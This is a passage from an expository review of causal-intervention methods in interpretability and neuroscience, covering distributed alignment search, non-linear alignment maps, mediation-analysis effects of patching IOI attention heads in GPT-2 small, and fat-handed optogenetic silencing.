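Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the published scores with those for whole-state patching. DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 comparisons, one for each task and model size. The other six methods scored higher in only 112 of 1,740.

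They also found an error in the released code, which swaps the token positions of the base and source sentences. This affects the 19 tasks in which the two sentences can differ in length before the patched word. They corrected it and reran those tasks at five model sizes. The median score for patching along the difference between class averages rose from 0.58–0.78 to 0.96–0.98 times the whole-state score. The scores of linear classifiers trained on the states rose to 0.96–1.00 times, while retrained DAS remained at 1.9–3.7 times. The error had therefore made some simpler methods look worse than they were, but it didn't explain why DAS scored higher.

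The benchmark's paper suggests that much of DAS's lead comes from training on the model's outputs. To correct for this, it also reports selectivity, which is a method's score minus its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. A method that can force any answer should do well on both tasks, so its selectivity should be low. On the median task, DAS was more selective than whole-state patching only for the two smallest of the nine model sizes. The median ratio of DAS's selectivity to that of whole-state patching ranged from 0.52 to 1.70 across the sizes.

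The comparison supports one of the benchmark's main findings about how models work. In Pythia-1b, information about "No" moves first to "that", then to the auxiliary verb and then to the main verb. Whole-state patching has its largest effect along the same path. But DAS also reports effects of 1.1–1.4 T at "No" from layer 6 to layer 8, where whole-state patching gives at most 0.06 T. Holding attention fixed removes at least 97% of the DAS effects. Someone who relied on DAS alone could wrongly conclude that the model still uses the information at "No" in those layers.

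The sentiment result is less certain. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the original code on Pythia-1.4b and got an average of 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. The published 109.8% may therefore partly reflect chance.

### Maps that can fit almost any hypothesis

A trained intervention can also make a network answer correctly more often than it does on its own. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) noticed that interchange intervention accuracy under DAS is sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, and suggested that DAS may partly "learn the task".

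DAS rotates the state, replaces some of the rotated coordinates with those from the source run, and rotates back. Grant and colleagues describe how the same procedure works with any invertible function, called an alignment map, in place of the rotation. The definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, doesn't require the map to be linear.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if alignment maps can be as complex as we like, any algorithm for a task fits any network under five assumptions:

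- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as pieces of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's variables in order.
- The network solves the task.

To see why in a simplified case, suppose the algorithm has one intermediate variable, V. Every input x has its own state, so the map can relabel that state as a pair consisting of V's value on x and a code that identifies x. Patching V from another input combines that input's value of V with the code for x. If the two values differ, no input produces this pair, so the map can send it back to any unused state, including one from which the later layers give the output the algorithm predicts. Each successful patch uses a divergent state selected for its effect, and the network never has to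 compute V because the map does.

A map like this is close to a lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't establish whether training on a limited set of examples would produce such a map, so they tested this on two tasks.

The first task asks whether x₁ = x₂ has the same truth value as x₃ = x₄. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, which introduced DAS, found a perfect alignment for the equality relations. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer of a small network, which seemed to show where the network used the variables. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached more than 80% accuracy even in a network with random weights.

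In practice, the maps didn't fit every hypothesis. When the hypothesis was that the network copies x₁ and compares everything afterwards, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small to find the alignment, since the states seem to contain x₁.

The second task was IOI, with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised variable was whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy in untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because untrained models don't solve the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps followed the model's performance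 much more closely and approached perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

Comparing a map's accuracy with the network's accuracy exposes cases where the network is untrained. It doesn't help when the network solves the task, because both accuracies are then close to 100%. Even when only one algorithm appears to score perfectly, the result can mislead, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* had already shown that several algorithms can fit the same network.

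### Replies to the non-linear result

One defence is to require an alignment to work on inputs unlike its training inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear IOI maps failed, which suggests that the maps learned something about the specific names. They agree that generalisation should be crucial to these analyses. However, the maps did generalise to new examples with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test isn't enough. Generalisation also doesn't rule out the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured, since a push shared by all inputs carries over to new ones.

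*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) places the theorem in an older philosophical debate. Critics of computational explanation have long argued that almost any physical system implements any computation under a contrived enough translation. Many people expected stricter causal requirements to block this argument, but the theorem shows that they aren't sufficient by themselves. The paper connects the problem to the question of when an approximate account explains a system better than a more accurate one. On that view, an imperfectly accurate linear map could explain more than a complicated map with perfect accuracy.

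But a preference for simple maps needs a justification. An interventionist account such as Woodward's concerns manipulation, control and what would happen if things were different, and a contrived map can give correct answers about all the interventions it covers. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that any further requirement on maps would have to be justified by something outside a purely interventionist account.

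The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks store information along directions. Sutter and colleagues say their IOI results incline them towards this hypothesis, but they can't yet make a formal argument for it. There is also growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and researchers who use only linear maps could miss it. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

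Linear maps have this problem too. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that a linear map can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate a hypothesised variable. More expressive maps make this more likely. In one of the paper's tasks, a map that combines a rotation with a further linear step made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Even when researchers find such an imitation, the network may also contain the real variable, stored non-linearly. *Parasite Features* therefore recommends trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail, provided that researchers check whether the pathway they find is an imitation.

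## Mixing two runs: effects that depend on the rest of the network

A patched run combines one component's value from the source input with everything else from the base input, so the component's measured effect can depend on which input supplied everything else. In the three-variable network, copying A = 1 into the x = 0 run switched Y on, but copying A = 0 into the x = 1 run did not change Y. Medical statisticians encountered this problem long before interpretability researchers did, and interpretability researchers have borrowed their definitions.

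### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that doesn't. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gives the example of a drug that treats a disease but gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, the mediator, which may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works.

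Researchers can measure the drug's direct effect by giving everyone the same dose of aspirin, which blocks the indirect route, and comparing treated with untreated patients. They can't isolate the indirect effect in the same way, because there is no variable they could fix to block the direct route.

Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug but give each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken with the drug. Let a stand for treatment and a′ for no treatment. M(a) is the patient's aspirin dose under treatment, and Y(a′, M(a)) is the outcome without treatment but with that dose. The natural indirect effect is the average over patients of

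Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′)).

The last term is simply the outcome for an untreated patient. The natural direct effect does the reverse, giving the drug while keeping aspirin at its untreated level:

Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a′)).

In a linear model, the natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in a nonlinear model they may not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the natural indirect effect is zero too, even though the drug and aspirin together help the patient.

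### Combining two worlds

Nobody can observe Y(a′, M(a)) for a real patient. To find out how much aspirin the patient takes under treatment, doctors must give the treatment, so they can't also observe the patient's outcome without it. Statisticians call Y(a′, M(a)) a cross-world quantity because it combines what would happen in two incompatible situations. They can estimate its average if they assume that, among patients with the same measured characteristics, the doses a patient might take are unrelated to how that patient would respond. *Mediated probabilities of causation* describes this as a strong assumption that is "unenforceable even in a randomized experiment".

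Some effects cannot be identified even if no hidden factor influences two of the variables. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, study effects along chosen paths through a causal graph. Suppose x affects R, R affects Y directly, and R also affects Y through V. To isolate the effect along x → R → V → Y, V must respond to the value R has when x is 1, while Y responds directly to the value R has when x is 0. Avin and colleagues call R a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who gives one account and then another. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains the problem in terms of the single arrow from x to R, which would have to carry two values of x at once.

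A simplified version of the example in Avin and colleagues' proof shows why experiments fail here. Let V equal R, and let Y be 1 if either V or R is 1. Two populations each consist of three groups of equal size.

| Group | Population 1: R if x = 0 | R if x = 1 | Y along the chosen route | Population 2: R if x = 0 | R if x = 1 | Y along the chosen route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
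| Second | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both populations, R is 1 for two-thirds of people when x is 0 and for one-third when x is 1, so experiments can't distinguish the populations. But Y along the chosen route is 1 for everyone in population 1 and for two-thirds of people in population 2. Since Y is normally 1 for two-thirds of people when x is 0, the effect along the route is one-third in population 1 and zero in population 2.

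Avin and colleagues prove that a recanting witness always has this consequence unless researchers make further assumptions, such as linearity. Statisticians are still working on the problem. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a graph with four routes from cause to outcome, where a recanting witness leaves the effects along two of them undetermined.

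An artificial network removes this obstacle, because a researcher can run the same network on both inputs, store M(a) and insert it into the run on a′, which produces Y(a′, M(a)) exactly. Researchers can also measure effects along chosen routes. Wang and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small with path patching, in which a head's value from another input reaches the output directly, while the routes through other attention heads carry the head's original value. The head is therefore a recanting witness, but the researcher can still compute the result.

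But the combination is still artificial, and a patch produces it in the network whether or not any input ever would. A doctor can't similarly produce an untreated patient with the aspirin habits that the same patient would have had under treatment.

### The route around every component

The structure of a transformer guarantees such a mixture whenever a researcher patches a single component and the inputs differ elsewhere in the stream. Let h be the output of one attention head at some layer, and let r be the sum of everything else in the residual stream just after that layer's attention step. This sum includes the stream that entered the layer and the outputs of the layer's other heads. The stream then contains

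r + h on the clean input, and r′ + h′ on the corrupted input.

Denoising the head gives r′ + h, and noising it gives r + h′. In both cases, the later layers receive information about one input from the head and about the other from the rest of the stream. The stream that entered the layer is a recanting witness, because the head's output reflects the stream's value on one input and r reflects the stream's value on the other.

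The same holds for an MLP, where r is the stream just before the MLP adds its output. In models such as Pythia, which run attention and the MLP in parallel, the route around a head also includes the MLP of its layer. Patching the whole stream replaces everything at that position, but it doesn't show which component mattered.

### The interaction effect

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this structure to work out what denoising and noising measure. Let a now be the clean input, a′ the corrupted input, and M the component. Denoising measures

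Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′),

which is Pearl's natural indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call it the pure indirect effect. Noising measures

Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).

They call this the natural indirect effect, so the same name stands for different quantities in their paper and in Pearl's. "Pure effect" and "noising effect" avoid the confusion. The noising effect equals the pure effect plus an interaction effect,

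INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′).

The interaction is the component's effect when everything else comes from the clean input, minus its effect when everything else comes from the corrupted input. The total effect is the sum of the pure effect, the interaction and the pure direct effect. The pure direct effect is the change in the output when everything except the component moves from corrupted to clean.

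We can calculate all of these for the network with A = x, B = 1 − x and Y = max(0, A + B − 1). The clean input is x = 1, the corrupted input is x = 0, and we patch A. Y is 0 in both ordinary runs, 1 after denoising and 0 after noising. The pure effect is 1 − 0 = 1, the interaction is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1, and the noising effect is 0. The table also includes the redundant network, where either A or B is enough to switch Y on, and a network in which Y needs both.

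| | Cancelling: B = 1 − x, Y = max(0, A + B − 1) | Redundant: B = x, Y = max(A, B) | Both needed: B = x, Y = min(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure effect of A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Noising effect of A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pure direct effect | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total effect | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Denoising measures a component's "pure" effect while the rest of the network is in the state that the corrupted input produces, so the effect still depends on that state. If the cancelling network's clean input is x = 0 instead, A's pure effect becomes 0 and its noising effect becomes −1. The interaction stays at −1 because its formula is symmetric in the two inputs.

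Medical statisticians also choose between such measures according to the question they want to answer. *Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects* (Peña, 2023) describes one for harmful exposures such as smoking. It compares people as they are with the same people if the mediator took the value it would have had without the exposure, which resembles noising. This measure is suited to estimating what removing a harm would achieve, rather than what the exposure would do to people who had never had it.

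### Why distant inputs interact more

Suppose the later layers turned a single number z into the output z². Let the component change z by m and the rest of the stream change it by b. Starting from z = 0, the four runs give (m + b)², m², b² and 0, so the interaction is

(m + b)² − m² − b² = 2mb.

Doubling both changes makes the interaction four times as large. If the output were 3z + 5 instead, the interaction would be zero, because a change of m would have the same effect whatever the starting value of z.

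Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version, in which m and b are lists of numbers and

INT = mᵀHb.

H contains the second derivatives of the output, which describe how its slope changes, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is at most the length of m times the length of b times the greatest curvature in that region. Inputs that differ more usually produce larger m and b, which raises this limit. The interaction can still be small if the output is nearly linear in the relevant directions. It is zero if the later computation is affine (a constant plus a weighted sum) over that region, or if either the component or the rest of the stream is the same for both inputs.

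The cancelling network shows this with a kink instead of a smooth curve. In both ordinary runs, A + B − 1 is 0, which is where max(0, ·) bends. Denoising raises the sum to 1 and Y rises with it, but noising lowers the sum to −1 and Y doesn't change.

Choosing prompts that differ as little as possible can reduce these interactions, but it can also remove evidence that some components matter. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' main experiments on the IOI task paired each clean sentence with a corrupted one from the same template that had three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. When they made the prompts more similar by using symmetric name swaps, the interactions nearly disappeared and noising ranked the heads almost as denoising did. But noising then left out of the top 26 all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help the model detect the repeated name.

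### Heads that noising or denoising misses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the three-name prompts to measure every head on 1,000 pairs. The table lists six heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit, with effects in points of logit difference. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the ranks run from most helpful to most harmful among all 144 heads.

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by noising effect |
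|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H9 is a name mover, a head that copies the correct name to the output. Inserting its clean output into a corrupted run, where no other head supplies that name, has a large effect. Replacing its output in a clean run with its corrupted output, called noising, lowers the score by only 0.294 points, about a ninth as much. Noising even makes L9H6, another name mover, look like one of the most harmful heads in the model.

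The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. A previous token head marks the word after the first "John" with the information that "John" came before it. An induction head at the second "John" uses that mark to find the first one, and the S-inhibition heads pass the result on. Copying one of these signals into a corrupted run has almost no effect because the rest of the chain still has corrupted values, whereas removing it from a clean run breaks a chain that was working.

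L10H7 hurts performance by either measure. Wang and colleagues found that negative name movers lower the score of whatever name they attend to, and speculated that this helps the model avoid very confident mistakes.

A researcher who kept the 26 highest-ranked heads would therefore get a different circuit from each procedure. The top 26 under noising include all nine of the circuit's duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, while the top 26 under denoising include only one of them, L5H5. Four backup heads rank between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising.

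### How Wang and colleagues found the backup heads

Wang and colleagues noticed that each type of head in their circuit had several copies. To check whether they had overlooked any name movers, they removed all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then used path patching on the damaged model to look for heads that now affected the output directly, and called the eight strongest backup name movers.

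Before the name movers were removed, four of these eight heads behaved much like name movers, and two attended equally to both names and copied both. Another mainly copied the first mention of the repeated name, and the last seemed to copy the subject of each clause. Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout had made the model tolerant of damage, but they didn't test this. Researchers now call this kind of compensation self-repair.

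A test of the intact model can easily miss such heads. If two identical circuits feed an OR gate, either one reproduces the full behaviour, so a researcher who finds one has no reason to look for the other. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without backup or negative name movers, and its logit difference was within 0.1 points of the full model's, compared with 0.46 points for the circuit that included them.

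They therefore added a completeness test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether both changed in the same way. Removing random sets of heads or whole functional groups produced only small differences between their circuit and the full model. A search that picked heads one by one to maximize the difference found sets with a gap of up to 3.09 points, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. So the circuit of 26 heads is still incomplete, even though finding the backup heads had improved it.

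Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how each backup head's noising effect changed after the name movers were removed. The effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 for L10H2 and went from −0.36 to 0.24 for L11H2, which normally hurts performance, but it barely changed for three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers. This is consistent with the results of Wang and colleagues, who selected heads by their direct effect after the knockout, not by how much that effect had grown. They also replaced outputs with averages, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from single prompts.

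The noising effect of the negative name mover L10H7 changed more, from −1.25 to 0.27. The model's tolerance for losing its name movers therefore seems to depend partly on this head no longer opposing the correct answer, as well as on other heads taking over the copying.

### Removing more heads can do less damage

Groups of components also interact. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 4.75 points on average, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing all the heads had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

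The other 118 heads explain the difference. Replacing their outputs lowers performance by 1.44 points when the circuit is intact, so they normally help. Once the circuit is ablated, replacing them raises performance by 1.08 points, so they now push the model towards the wrong name. The 4.75 points measured by ablating the circuit therefore include harm from heads that normally help, which is an intervention artifact and not part of the circuit's own contribution.

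Single-head scores have the same problem. The noising effects of the circuit's 26 heads, measured one at a time, add up to 5.66 points, but ablating the heads together has an effect of 4.75 points. Many of the heads belong to one chain, so ablating one already disrupts what the others contribute. In all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head, ablating one head reduced the effect of ablating the other.

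Single ablations can also understate the combined effect of two components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated early MLPs in GPT-2 small on the greater-than task, where the model must continue a sentence with a later year. Ablating MLP 1 lowered performance by 0.374 points and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of the two. The MLPs overlap in function, so each partly compensates for the loss of the other. An earlier study of this circuit had described the early MLPs as a chain, but it hadn't ablated them in combination.

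Checking every combination is impossible. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is manageable, but 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets of them.

### Error or information

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele's *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (2015), which treats the interaction as a distinct effect with a medical meaning. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* gives an example. Smoking may widen small veins in the eye, and wide veins may be linked to strokes. A doctor would want to know whether wide veins raise the risk of stroke even in people who have never smoked, which would be pure mediation, or only in smokers, which would be mediated interaction.

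In GPT-2 small, the interaction seems informative in the same way. It is strongly negative for the name movers, positive for the heads that detect repetition, and positive for the negative name movers, whose pure effects are negative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues interpret these patterns, respectively, as backup compensation, dependence on context, and harm that other heads partly oppose. Ranking heads by pure effect alone would miss most of the heads that detect repetition, even though the task depends on them.

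The interaction is a useful warning because it takes only two ordinary runs and two patched ones to calculate, and a large value means that no single number describes the component's importance. In the cancelling network, the interaction of −1 would show that the denoising result depends on B's value.

It is much less reliable as a guide to what a component does. It is −1 in both the cancelling and the redundant network, although A normally carries information to Y only in the redundant one. The pure direct effect, calculated from the same four runs, is 0 in the cancelling network and 1 in the redundant one, so it distinguishes them.

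The IOI heads show the same weakness. All four backup heads that resemble name movers have negative interactions, but three of them hardly respond when the name movers are gone, so a negative interaction doesn't establish that a head stands in for them. The fourth, L10H2, does respond, but its interaction is only −0.07. A negative value can also arise without any other head reacting, because the normalisation step before the logits can shrink a head's contribution when the rest of the stream is large.

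Positive interactions are also ambiguous because they occur both in the heads that detect repetition and in the negative name movers. These two groups depend on the S-inhibition heads in opposite ways: removing an S-inhibition head makes a repetition detector less useful and a negative name mover less harmful. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this difference by ablating heads in pairs, and they say single-head interactions can't reveal it.

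They could also check their interpretation against roles that Wang and colleagues had already established by removing groups of heads. Researchers rarely have known roles to check against, except in a few well-studied circuits and in networks compiled from a known program. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that in models whose parts have less distinct functions, interactions may combine several relationships and be hard to interpret.

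For 22 of the 26 heads, the pure effect also varied between prompts by more than its average size. L10H0, a name mover, had an average pure effect of 0.821 points, but the reported interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.05. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives a precise estimate of the mean, but the head may have little effect, or the opposite effect, on a particular sentence.

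## Manipulations that change more than their target

Drugs diffuse into neighbouring tissue and light scatters, so physiologists often change more than they intend. This can violate Woodward's condition that an intervention on X may affect Y only through X. Philosophers call an intervention that violates this condition "fat-handed", like a hand that aims for one piano key and hits several.

Scheines, in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, distinguishes two ways an intervention on X can change more than X. In the first, it also changes another variable, Z, which affects Y. Researchers who have measured Z can check whether X and Y are still associated among cases with the same value of Z, but this can mislead them if something unmeasured affects both Z and Y. In the second, the intervention affects Y directly, which Scheines calls fatal to causal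 inference.

A linear example shows how large the error can be. Suppose one unit of an intervention raises X by α, and one unit of X raises Y by β. The intervention then raises Y by αβ, and dividing this by the change in X gives β. This works even if the intervention controls X only partly and a hidden factor affects both X and Y. Economists call it an instrumental-variable estimate, and the intervention is the instrument. But if the intervention also raises Y by γ through another route, the same division gives

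(αβ + γ)/α = β + γ/α.

If X has no effect, the estimate is γ/α instead of zero. This error grows as the intervention's effect on X gets weaker, and more data doesn't reduce it.

### Two ways to raise total cholesterol

An intervention that changes only the intended variable can still mislead if that variable can reach the same value in several ways. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), call such a manipulation ambiguous. In their hypothetical example, total cholesterol consists of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

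In an example with invented numbers, a person's risk in percent is 10 + 0.2 × LDL − 0.3 × HDL. Someone with an LDL of 100 and an HDL of 50 has a total of 150 and a risk of 15%. The table shows three ways to raise the total by 10.

| What rises | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDL by 10 | 110 | 50 | 160 | 17% |
| LDL by 6, HDL by 4 | 106 | 54 | 160 | 15% |
| HDL by 10 | 100 | 60 | 160 | 12% |

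A randomised trial of one diet would correctly measure that diet's effects, but its results would not show that another diet with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite effect on disease.

In Spirtes and Scheines's example, total cholesterol is "medium" when exactly one component is high. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 if that component is HDL and 0.8 if it is LDL. Their figures imply a rate of about 0.48 in the whole population, so setting everyone's total to medium could prevent most of the disease or greatly increase it, depending on which component is high. They suggest reporting the whole range of possible effects, weighting each possibility by its probability, or answering "can't tell".

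Ambiguity differs from fat-handedness. Total cholesterol can't rise unless one of its components does, so a change in LDL is part of raising the total rather than a side effect. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, sets two requirements that distinguish the problems. The effect of interest must be determinate under ideal interventions, and researchers must be able to work it out from the intervention available to them. The effect of total cholesterol on heart disease fails the first requirement. A fat-handed drug may fail only the second, in which case a more selective drug would solve the problem.

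Whether the first requirement holds also depends on the outcome. Spirtes and Scheines describe a variant in which medium cholesterol gives a 0.3 probability of heart disease whichever component is high. The manipulation is then unambiguous for heart disease but still ambiguous for a disease that depends on HDL alone. The same question arises for other variables that combine several quantities, such as the activity of a brain region.

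### Silencing spreads further than the light

To find out what a brain region does, neuroscientists often silence it with light and watch for a change in behaviour. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, tested how local this silencing is. They compared eight methods in awake mice that weren't performing a task, shining a beam 0.4 mm wide on the cortex and recording from neurons at various distances from the beam.

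Three of the methods directly silence pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, using the light-driven ion pumps Arch and Jaws or the light-gated channel GtACR1. The other five excite inhibitory neurons, which then silence the pyramidal neurons around them. The table's last column gives the distance at which silencing was half as strong as at the centre, when the centre had lost 90% of its spikes.

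| Method | Light needed | Half-strength distance |
|---|---|---|
| Exciting inhibitory neurons in mice bred to carry the light-sensitive protein | 0.5–1.5 mW removed over 80% of spikes | More than 1 mm |
| Exciting inhibitory neurons after injecting a virus at one spot | Silencing was slightly weaker | About 0.5 mm |
| Arch or Jaws | About ten times as much for similar silencing | More than 1 mm |
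| GtACR1 | 0.1 mW removed over 80% of spikes | 0.8 mm |

A mouse's brain is about 10 mm long, so a region with a 1 mm radius can include several areas. Li and colleagues tested Arch in one mouse and Jaws and GtACR1 in two each, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the finding that all of them spread.

Li and colleagues conclude that silencing spreads because silenced neurons stop exciting their neighbours, which then become quieter too. Scattered light doesn't explain most of the spread. Blue light fell to half its intensity within 0.135 mm to the side, and orange light produced a similar pattern of silencing despite filling a volume 28 times as large. Silencing also arrived about 10 ms later 2 mm from the centre than at the centre itself. Inhibitory neurons in the surrounding tissue fired less as well, so extra inhibition can't have quietened the pyramidal neurons there.

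This coupling can even reverse the direct effect of the light. Li and colleagues used a beam 2 mm wide to excite nearly all the inhibitory neurons of one type. In weak light, those neurons fired less, although the light was pushing them to fire more. Two equations with illustrative numbers show how this can happen. Let E and I be the activity of the excitatory and inhibitory neurons, p the outside input to the first group and q the extra push that the light gives the second. Suppose that activity settles where

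E = 2E − 3I + p and I = E − I + q.

Solving these equations gives E = 2p − 3q and I = p − q. With p = 10 and no light, E is 20 and I is 10. With q = 2, E falls to 14 and I to 8, because the inhibitory neurons lose more excitation from E than they gain from the light. In the mice, their activity rose again only in stronger light, once most pyramidal neurons were silent. The recordings included just ten inhibitory neurons, but they fit an earlier theoretical prediction for networks in which inhibition prevents runaway excitation.

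Li and colleagues warn that using light to silence a region next to an important one could change behaviour and produce a false positive, because the silencing can spread. Stronger light makes this more likely. Raising the power from 1.5 to 10 mW silenced a wider area of cortex, though silencing at the centre was about equally complete across that range. They suggest silencing many points around the region, mapping the effect on behaviour, and using the known spread to calculate where the important tissue lies.

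### Neighbours that respond in different directions

Averages over many neurons can hide differences between them. Andrei, Debes and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, used light to silence excitatory neurons in the upper layers of the primary visual cortex in two monkeys. The monkeys had to detect striped patterns that appeared for 300 ms at different contrasts. The light came on during a random half of the trials and reduced firing at the lit site by about 25%.

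Andrei and colleagues recorded 214 units (single neurons or small groups) about 0.3 mm away whose firing changed significantly with the light. Of these, 42.5% fired less at all contrasts and 8.9% fired more at all contrasts. Another 28.5% fired more at low contrast and less at high contrast, while 20.1% did the reverse. These percentages include only units that responded to the light, so they don't show how much of the surrounding tissue was affected. The four groups also divide a continuous range of responses.

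Stray light is an unlikely explanation. The distant units probably carried the light-sensitive protein, so stray light should have suppressed them even when the screen was blank, but their firing didn't change in that condition. In the distant units that were suppressed, the effect took 93 ms to appear, compared with 31 ms at the lit site. Andrei and colleagues reproduced all four patterns in a simple model by varying how strongly a neuron's input from the silenced network depended on contrast. Such differences could therefore have produced the patterns, though the model doesn't show that they did.

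Li and colleagues found mainly suppression at similar distances, whereas most units in the monkeys responded in other ways. Several differences could explain this. The monkeys were looking at patterns, the light removed a much smaller share of the spikes, and Li and colleagues reported averages across neurons.

The mixed responses may affect behaviour. In ten sessions, more than half of the distant units were suppressed at all contrasts. In those sessions, at the lowest contrast above zero, the monkeys reported the pattern on 9.3% of trials with light and 19.5% without. In the other eleven sessions, the light made no consistent difference. If the surrounding activity caused this difference between sessions, "silencing a patch of visual cortex" is an ambiguous manipulation, because the same light can leave the network in different states.

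That evidence is fairly weak. Andrei and colleagues sorted the sessions by their recordings instead of controlling the distant responses, and the difference at low contrast was only just significant (p = 0.04). In six of the mixed sessions, the light also impaired detection at 20% contrast. The impairment fits the responses of the units they recorded most often in those sessions, but it complicates their claim that behaviour suffers consistently only when the whole network is suppressed.

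### Two neurons under one light

Researchers also use light to find out which neurons influence which others. *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* (Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues, 2023) explains why the light usually stimulates many neurons at once. In the paper's model, light intensity falls roughly with the square of the distance from the source, but the number of neurons at that distance grows with the square. The current in each neuron falls more slowly than the intensity, so total stimulation is greater at 0.5 mm than at 0.1 mm.

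In a simulation of three neurons, A, B and C, light stimulates A and B, but only B influences C. Because A and B tend to fire together, C often fires just after A, and standard correlation and regression methods wrongly indicate a connection from A to C.

Suppose half of the moments examined contain a light pulse. A and B each fire 80% of the time with a pulse and 10% of the time without one. C fires 50% of the time if B has fired and 10% of the time otherwise. C then fires on 39% of the occasions when A has fired and on 19% of those when it hasn't, so A seems to affect C although only B affects it directly. Using the light as an instrument makes the error worse. The pulse raises C's firing from 14% to 42% and A's from 10% to 80%, so the estimated effect of A is 0.28/0.70 = 0.4, which is actually B's effect. The error arises because the light is fat-handed, and its entire effect on C through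 B is attributed to A.

Lepperød and colleagues' remedy relies on the refractory period, the few milliseconds after a spike during which a neuron can't easily fire again. If A happens to have fired just before a pulse, the light still stimulates B and all the other neurons but can't make A fire. The procedure for testing A is as follows:

1. Deliver pulses at random times and record whether A fired in the 2 ms before each one.
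2. Measure how often C fires shortly after the pulse, separately for pulses when A was ready and pulses when it was refractory.
3. Divide the difference by the difference in how often A itself fired in response to the pulse.
4. Correct for the state of the network by subtracting any difference in C's firing that was already present one time window earlier.

| State at the pulse | Response of the tested neuron | Response of C |
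|---|---|---|
| A ready | 80% | 42% |
| A refractory | 0% | 42% |
| B ready | 80% | 42% |
| B refractory | 0% | 10% |

After step 3, the estimate for A is 0/0.8 = 0, and the estimate for B is 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. Both are correct.

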